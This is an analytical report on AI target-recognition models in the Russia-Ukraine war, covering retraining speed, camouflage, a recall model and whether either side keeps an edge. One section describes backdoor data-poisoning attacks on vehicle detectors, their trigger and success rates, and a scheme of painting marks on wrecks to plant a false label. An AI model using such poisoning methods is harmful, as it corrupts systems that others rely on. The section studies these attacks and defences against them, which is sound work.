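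Small models like the Avengers team's are also quicker to retrain, but each covers a narrower range of cameras and conditions. Armies can keep a large model on a server to label new footage, then train the small onboard model on that labeled footage. In their synthetic-image study, Fokkinga and colleagues had a general detector draw boxes around anything matching the words "military vehicle", and the boxes looked accurate when they checked them. Those pictures were easy, and the researchers already knew each vehicle's type, so the detector only had to locate it. But if large models could label striped trucks in drone video as accurately, they would speed up one of the slowest steps in retraining.

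### When the training data is the target

Retraining also gives an enemy a chance to corrupt the model by planting misleading examples in the training data. This is called data poisoning. One form creates a "backdoor", where the model learns to link a particular mark with the wrong label but works normally when the mark is absent. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the mark, so the model can pass the test.

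In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a poisoning attack on detectors for civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patterned square to some training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck". When they poisoned 20% of the pictures, the newer of two detectors made the intended mistake in at most 10% of attempts. At 40%, the attack succeeded in up to about half of attempts, but the detector's F1 score on clean pictures fell from 95% to between 65 and 77%. A test on correctly labelled pictures would reveal a drop that large. The detector also often gave clean pictures the wrong label, so the false training labels may have had more effect than the squares.

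The researchers then built AutoDetect to find poisoned pictures before training. It compresses each picture and tries to reconstruct it. Because the software was trained on ordinary photographs, it reconstructs odd patterns badly, and it flags pictures with a large error in any one area. Given one poisoned and one clean military picture, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for an existing method.

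AutoDetect did little better than chance on the smallest squares, which were ten pixels wide. The researchers doubt that such small squares can do much harm, but when they attacked the newer detector with 30% of the pictures poisoned, the ten-pixel square had the highest success rate of any size, 39%. This result is a reason not to dismiss small marks, although sizes may not be directly comparable between the two experiments. AutoDetect also checks only for odd patterns, so it would miss an ordinary picture with a false label.

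This attack was done in a laboratory on pictures from public sources, so it is not evidence that Russia or Ukraine has poisoned the other's data. An outsider would also struggle to tell a poisoned update from one spoiled by careless labelling.

An enemy might not need access to the database, because it controls what its own vehicles look like. Suppose Russian crews painted a white cross on every wrecked truck for a month. Ukrainian annotators would label the trucks as destroyed, and the next model might learn that a cross means a wreck. The crews could then paint crosses on working trucks. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the trick, because every label would be correct.

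Mixing trusted old pictures into the training data offers some protection against poisoned new ones. If 600 of 2,000 new pictures are poisoned, adding 8,000 trusted old pictures lowers the poisoned share from 30% to 6%. The protection shrinks if developers show the model the new pictures more often so that it learns a disguise quickly.

Federated training makes it harder to check the training pictures, because the server receives only the model updates produced from them. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of security software for drones, describes verifying the digital signature on each update, which confirms who sent it but not that the sender's pictures were sound, and testing the updates on held-out data before the new model goes to the whole fleet.

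All these checks take time, which an army in a hurry to retrain doesn't have. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new pictures are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Checking the 585 flagged pictures would take one person almost ten hours at a minute each. A team that wants to retrain overnight could assign more people, discard every flagged picture or skip the review. Discarding them all is the quickest safe choice, but it may remove the new disguise from the training data, because the detector can flag an unfamiliar paint pattern as readily as a poisoned picture.

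## What the cases share and whether either side keeps an edge

Whether a few extra days of checking matter depends on how soon the enemy changes something again. The documented cases give little support for any particular estimate of how long an advantage lasts in this war, though commentators often say it is only a few weeks.

### The cases side by side

| What changed | Who or what changed it | Loss | Evidence for the loss | Time to recover |
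|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian columns left the filmed roads, 2022 | Russian forces, by retreating | Much of the roadside-camera models' usefulness | CSIS's interviews, without figures | None; the team moved on to drone footage |
| Snow in Maven's pictures | The weather | Accuracy of about 60% overall, 30% in snow | Apparently US military measurements | Unknown |
| Background noise around Zvook's microphones | Season and location | Recall on small drones fell from 94% to 60% | Measured by people connected with Zvook | No time given; newer models reached 74% |
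| Tyres on bombers, 2023 | Russian forces, perhaps to fool missiles | Recognition of parked aircraft, by an unknown amount | A US official's statement | Unknown |
| Stripes on trucks, 2026 | Russian forces | Unknown, possibly very little | Expert inference | Unknown |
| Jet engines on attack drones, from 2024 | Iranian and Russian designers | Warning time and interceptions; effect on models unknown | Ukrainian officials' figures | Incomplete in October 2026 |
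| The Lancet's target lock, early 2024 | Probably its manufacturer | Perhaps the lock itself | Inference from published videos | Between a few weeks and a year |
| GPS jamming of Excalibur shells, 2023 | Russian forces | Hit rate fell from over half to under 10% | Ukrainian visual observation | No recovery reported |
| GPS jamming of JDAM bombs, 2023 | Russian forces | Hit rate dropped within weeks | Ukrainian assessments | About three months, then a second drop |
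| Fog in front of daylight cameras, late 2025 | The weather, which Russian forces exploited | Sight of Russian vehicles | Analysts' accounts | About two months |

Among these cases, only Maven and Zvook have recognition scores under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Maven's scores fell in snow and Zvook's fell in spring, and the enemy caused neither drop. Nobody has published scores for the cases where Russian forces changed something that could mislead a model, as with the tyres and the stripes. The best measurements of accuracy lost to enemy action come from GPS-guided weapons, which don't use recognition models. Even taken together, these cases don't show that Russian disguises have halved the recall of Ukrainian models.

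The lack of published scores also doesn't show that disguises have no effect on accuracy. A developer who measured a large drop on striped trucks would have good reason not to publish it, because doing so would show Russia that the paint works.

In most of the cases, the change cost little or nothing, and the software or weapon had not been prepared for it. Jet engines are the main exception, because Russia had to design new airframes and set up production. They have also caused one of the longest-lasting problems. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that rate in late September, and a month later Ukraine was stopping about two thirds of the jet drones. If the two figures are comparable, the defence improved quickly, though either faster interceptors or better recognition could explain the improvement. Russia evidently expects the jets to remain useful. Zelensky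 cited internal Russian documents on planned spending in 2027 on jet drones and other one-way attack drones, and Zoria's headline puts that spending at $12 billion.

The evidence is weakest on how long models take to recover. No public account appears to give both the date of an enemy change and the date an updated model dealt with it.

### Where "a few weeks" comes from

A CEPA article on the foggy winter of 2025 says that analysts put the development cycle at "just a few weeks", but the two analysts it quotes gave longer ranges. Samuel Bendett, the CNA adviser, concluded in summer 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and drone defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, said that a cycle typically took a few months but sometimes shrank to a few weeks, as when Russia changed radio frequencies to avoid jamming. Neither analyst was talking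 about recognition models. The article also says that technology in Ukraine evolves 12 times faster than in an American cycle of three or four years, which works out at three to four months.

Phachulia (2026) goes further in *Innovation Under Fire* and writes that the war has compressed development cycles from years into "weeks or even days". She makes this claim in an introduction, about Ukrainian defence, government and industry in general, and gives no measurement to support it. Patt's figures are for particular equipment: three months for a radio and six weeks for Excalibur.

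People discussing AI models have been less exact. Humphreys told RFE/RL that any one paint job would work only briefly, but he gave no number. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine was adapting "continuously". Moore, the former Central Command official, complained that two updates a year were too few. The colleague whose view Allen passed on in the same discussion said models ought to change weekly, but he didn't say how often anyone manages to update them. CSIS's figure of about a week for Zvook is the closest to an actual duration, but it covers only the collection of recordings and probably comes from the developers.

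The cycle of adaptation may not be as short for AI models as it is for radios. A crew can change a radio's frequency by adjusting a setting or swapping a part, and finds out on the next flight whether it worked. Russia could change its paint as quickly as its radios, but Ukraine would probably take longer to update a model than a radio, because developers first need examples of the new disguise.

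Even the fog, which the CEPA article presents as a case of fast adaptation, helped Russia for about two months after its vehicles began using it in October. Russia's territorial gains peaked on 1 and 2 December at about 27 square miles a day, averaged over a week, and fell to four by the end of the year. The article credits the decline to thermal cameras, which were a change of hardware rather than a new AI model. That is plausible, but Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded in December, which could have slowed its advance even without the cameras.

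### A simple model of the race

Simple arithmetic can show which delays matter most. Suppose Russia changes the look of its trucks every E weeks. Ukraine's adaptation delay, the time from such a change to a working update on its drones, is D weeks. The model's recall is a after an update and b after a Russian change. In each cycle, the model spends D weeks at b and the rest at a, which gives:

average recall = a − (a − b) × min(1, D/E)

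The "min" keeps the fraction from going above 1, because the model can't spend more than the whole cycle at its lower recall.

In an invented example, the model's recall is 90% when it is up to date (a) and 50% from the time Russia repaints its trucks until the next update (b). Russia repaints every six weeks, and Ukraine takes two weeks to update the model. The model spends a third of its time at 50%, so its average recall is about 77%. If the update takes six weeks, it arrives just as Russia repaints the trucks again, so recall stays at 50%.

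| Adaptation delay | Change every 3 weeks | Change every 6 weeks | Change every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 77% | 83% | 87% |
| 2 weeks | 63% | 77% | 83% |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The formula depends on D and E only through their ratio, so if Ukraine could make each Russian change take twice as long, it would gain as much as by halving its own delay. It could also raise b by training a model that copes better with unfamiliar paint. In the six-week example, raising b from 50% to 70% lifts the average to 83%, the same as cutting the delay from two weeks to one. When the delay is much longer than the enemy's cycle, a slightly faster update achieves nothing, and raising b is more useful.

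The formula leaves out several things that would help Ukraine. Repainting takes time and paint, so Russia may not keep up a six-week cycle for long. A new pattern also reaches only part of the truck fleet at first. If a fifth of the trucks have it, recall on all trucks falls only from 90% to 82%, and the six-week average is about 87%. Russia may also return to patterns the model was already trained on. If half of its changes were repeats that didn't lower recall, the average in the original example would rise from 77% to 83%. That assumes developers kept the old pictures in the training data, so that the model can still recognize the earlier patterns.

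Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. An update may not restore recall to 90%, and drones already in storage may still carry the old model. The formula also ignores precision.

The biggest simplification is the fixed cycle, because a sensible enemy would repaint when the old paint stops working. Suppose Russia needs one week after each Ukrainian update to notice its losses and repaint. With a two-week Ukrainian delay, the cycle lasts three weeks and average recall is 63%. If Russia needs four weeks instead, average recall rises to 77%, even though Ukraine's developers are no faster.

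Ukraine gains from keeping Russia uncertain about which trucks the model recognises. This should be easier with trucks than with long-range drones, because Russia can use the drones' modems to work out roughly where each one went down. Publishing videos of strikes on newly painted trucks may reduce that uncertainty by showing Russian crews which patterns have failed.

### The case for a lasting edge

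An informational edge means knowing more than the enemy, or knowing it sooner, about where forces are and what they are doing. The argument that Ukraine will keep such an edge probably starts with its archive of battlefield footage. Every disguise Ukraine films and labels can stay in the training data, so Russia gradually uses up the cheap ones. Bendett told Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, that developers want as varied a dataset as possible, and that nothing is more varied than footage from this battlefield. He thought more data would probably improve a machine's chances, but didn't claim it would make the machine reliable.

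A fast retraining system could be a more durable advantage than the archive. Kirichenko (2025) predicted in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* that the side with "the fastest and most adaptive AI" would dominate. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought that Delta's shared data could give Ukraine an advantage in training AI drones, and that the Kremlin's attempts to control volunteer developers might slow Russia down. These are analysts' predictions, and neither source compares how quickly each side updates its models. Still, the logic is sound, because the side that retrains faster regains accuracy sooner each time the enemy changes its disguises.

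The third argument is encryption. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes its AI software significantly slower to copy. CSIS doesn't say how much slower, and the manufacturers it interviewed have an interest in presenting their software as secure. The claim is believable, since anyone who captures a drone can open it and examine the wiring.

But Russian crews can learn to fool a model without copying it, by painting a truck and seeing whether it survives. Encryption only stops them from getting quicker feedback by testing patterns on a captured model.

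Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones, which it began using in 2024, shows that an edge can last longer than a few weeks. *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, a review of 2025 by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Ukraine quickly organised the approval and purchase of its own, but Russia kept its advantage. Russia doubled its output in September 2025 to more than 50,000 a month and had its own fibre plant in Saransk. A year later, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports, fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The idea was decades old and easy to copy, but Ukraine still took a long time to obtain enough cable and drones.

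The fibre case is a reason not to apply "a few weeks" to everything, but it is weaker evidence about models, because fibre had to be manufactured, whereas a finished software update costs almost nothing to copy. The enemy can also end an edge in recognition by repainting its equipment, without having to build a factory as it might to match an edge in production.

*How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, credits drones with changing the course of the war. But much of the advantage it describes is industrial. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38%. Relying less on China may help Ukraine keep producing drones if China restricts exports, but it doesn't help a drone's AI model recognise a truck that the enemy has repainted.

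### The case against it

The archive loses value as the war changes. The roadside-camera collection lost much of its usefulness when the Russians retreated, although all its labels were still correct. In 2025 Euromaidan Press described a countermeasure that would make old footage misleading without changing a drone's appearance. If an interceptor had been trained on how Russian drones usually fly, Russia could alter their flight patterns or program them to swerve when something approached.

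Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that much of the old data will become useful again. Snow returns every year, and a howitzer keeps roughly the same shape under new paint. Russia also has a limited number of cheap ways to hide a truck without making it harder to drive. The roadside cameras are an extreme case, because the vehicles disappeared from the scene.

Russia is collecting data too. Bendett told Jacobsen that both sides were probably training on battlefield footage, and that Russia had become much less open about its military AI since 2022. By 2025 Russia had partly integrated AI into drones that attacked Ukrainian cities, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Russia's defence ministry announced a training platform in October 2026, seven months after Ukraine said it would open its data to allies. Russia may have been working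 on the platform long before announcing it, so the gap between the announcements only roughly indicates how far behind it was.

However, equal archives would not cancel each other out, because Ukraine's footage mostly shows Russian equipment and Russia's mostly shows Ukrainian equipment. Each side is trying to find the other's trucks while hiding its own, and both could do well at one task and badly at the other. If each side finds 80% of the other's trucks, both armies have very good models, but neither has an edge.

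Allies and companies are spreading the data further. Britain has gained access to Ukraine's platform, and DefenseScoop reported on the commercial sale of labelled footage. Ukraine is sharing its data on purpose, though this means giving up some of its exclusive knowledge. Fedorov said in May 2026 that partners could train their models on data from a modern war while Ukraine got faster development of autonomous systems in return, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

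That looks like a good trade as long as the data doesn't reach Russia, since a British company with a better truck detector doesn't threaten Ukraine. The footage may also be worth less abroad than its volume suggests. The analyst Kateryna Bondar said in late 2024 that American officials and drone makers preferred data suited to a conflict with China over "a lot of footage of Ukrainian fields and forests" (West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). If Russia obtained the archive, it wouldn't learn much about finding Ukrainian trucks, but it could train its own detector of Russian trucks and test new paint on it. That would recover some of the feedback that encryption blocks.

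The sceptics' best reply is that an enemy can copy a retraining system as well as a weapon. *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*, published by the minor Ukrainian outlet RazomUA, argues that Russia competes by copying and scaling rather than by inventing. In November 2025 Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned systems, which the Ukrainian analyst Badrak described as essentially following Ukraine's blueprint. The article concludes that a country with enough resources can copy such an arrangement in months. It is about drone forces, but there is no obvious reason why a labelling team would be harder to copy than a drone brigade.

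An edge based on one model probably lasts only until the enemy finds a disguise that works. A faster retraining system could preserve an edge for months or longer if the enemy doesn't build one as good. Neither army has published its retraining delay, so outsiders can't tell whose is shorter now.

### Do the models matter yet?

Another objection is that this race hardly affects the war, because people still identify most of the targets. That argument was strong in 2024. That November, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* described military AI as experimental and used mostly in supporting roles. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The actual share of drones with AI may have been somewhat different, since units could also fit their own AI kits and Ukraine may not have received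 all 10,000 by December.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still found that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, but it described one Russian exception. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist said that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of a new drone a day, in test groups of two to six, and that these drones reportedly chose their own targets without an operator's approval. The drone is apparently the V2U. Bendett said the Russians had not publicly acknowledged it, so almost everything known about it comes from Ukrainian sources.

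The position in 2026 is less clear. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance for the final approach spread widely on FPV drones from 2025, and in 2026 on the longer-range drones that strike Russian supply roads. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these longer-range drones a year, but Axe doesn't estimate how many have AI. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a May report by the British military broadcaster Forces News that Ukrainian drones were using machine vision in the last several hundred metres.

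Other accounts from the same year stress the human role. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in decisions. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) explained in July that cheap attack drones usually can't hunt for targets on their own, because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. More expensive scout drones find the targets for them.

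These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. A drone that relies on target lock for the last 300 metres uses AI, but a person has identified its target. AI can therefore be common on the final approach while recognition models still choose few targets.

There seems to be no public count of AI-equipped drones for 2026. The nearest official figure is for Ukraine's capacity to make FPV drones, which is more than 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). If Ukraine built 8 million and only 2% had AI, that would be 160,000 AI-equipped drones, 16 times the 2024 purchase, and the sceptic could still correctly call them a small minority.

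Price is probably not the main obstacle. Makarchuk, Brave1's head of AI, put the cost of simple AI targeting at about $150 per drone in 2025. Fitting 8 million drones would therefore cost $1.2 billion, a large but not impossible sum for a country at war. Euromaidan Press reported that soldiers who had paid for poor versions of the technology didn't want to pay again, and many crews have since chosen fibre-optic drones instead. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) lists 231 fibre-optic models among the 650 drone systems the ministry approved between January and September. These figures count designs, so they don't show how many drones of each kind reached the front, and the announcement has no category for AI-equipped drones.

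The sceptical argument is weakest where people can't watch everything. The defence ministry's software already searches a large volume of drone video, although operators may have spotted many of the same targets themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that, according to the ministry, models trained on its data can also let a drone search a defined area and detect targets independently. In autumn 2026 Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, quoted an enthusiastic remark that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the operator may not see it at all. One remark can't establish how often this happens, but a drop in recall would do the most harm in such cases.

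The sceptics still seem to be right that people identify most targets, although nobody has published a count that would prove it. Concluding from this that model decay doesn't matter would be harder to justify, because the armies are adding recognition models mainly where human attention is scarce.

### What the enemy gives up by adapting

A recognition model can be useful even after the enemy has learned to fool it, because disguising vehicles takes work. In an invented example, Russia has 1,000 trucks within reach of Ukrainian drones, and two soldiers need four hours to repaint one. Repainting them all in a new pattern takes 8,000 hours of work. If 20 Ukrainians need a 40-hour week to collect pictures, label them and train an update, they spend 800 hours, a tenth as much.

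Russia may still think the paint worthwhile. If each pattern saves ten trucks, with their drivers and cargo, the painting takes 800 hours of work per truck saved. Ukraine is better off than if Russia had never needed to repaint anything, but worse off than if the model still recognised the trucks.

Changing how an army moves can limit it much more than changing its paint. When Russia parked its armoured vehicles and sent infantry ahead on foot, it preserved the vehicles, but its forces could no longer advance quickly or deeply after breaking through Ukrainian lines, according to CEPA. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* cites a Ukrainian soldier who said in 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk. Ukrainian troops there had to bring up supplies on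 foot. Losing the use of a road can leave a whole sector short of ammunition, even if the army could withstand the loss of a few vehicles a day.

Meduza describes the same effect along the front. Because drones can spot any attempt to gather forces, an advance of a hundred metres can take days or weeks of preparation. Recognition models account for only a small part of this effect, since people flew most of the drones and watched most of the video. These cases show that surveillance and attack can force an army into burdensome habits, but a model would add to that pressure only if it found targets that people would have missed.

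In the usual examples of simple tricks defeating advanced technology, the side using the trick also loses something. Treston Wheat, a geopolitical analyst, told Kirichenko that al-Qaeda avoided American electronic surveillance by switching to paper messages and couriers. The Americans lost a valuable source, but al-Qaeda's communication slowed because a courier takes far longer than a phone call.

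Even after a model stops working, it may continue to hinder the enemy. A Russian driver can't tell whether the drone overhead would recognise his truck, so he may keep using back roads or travelling only in fog long after a new paint scheme has made these precautions unnecessary.
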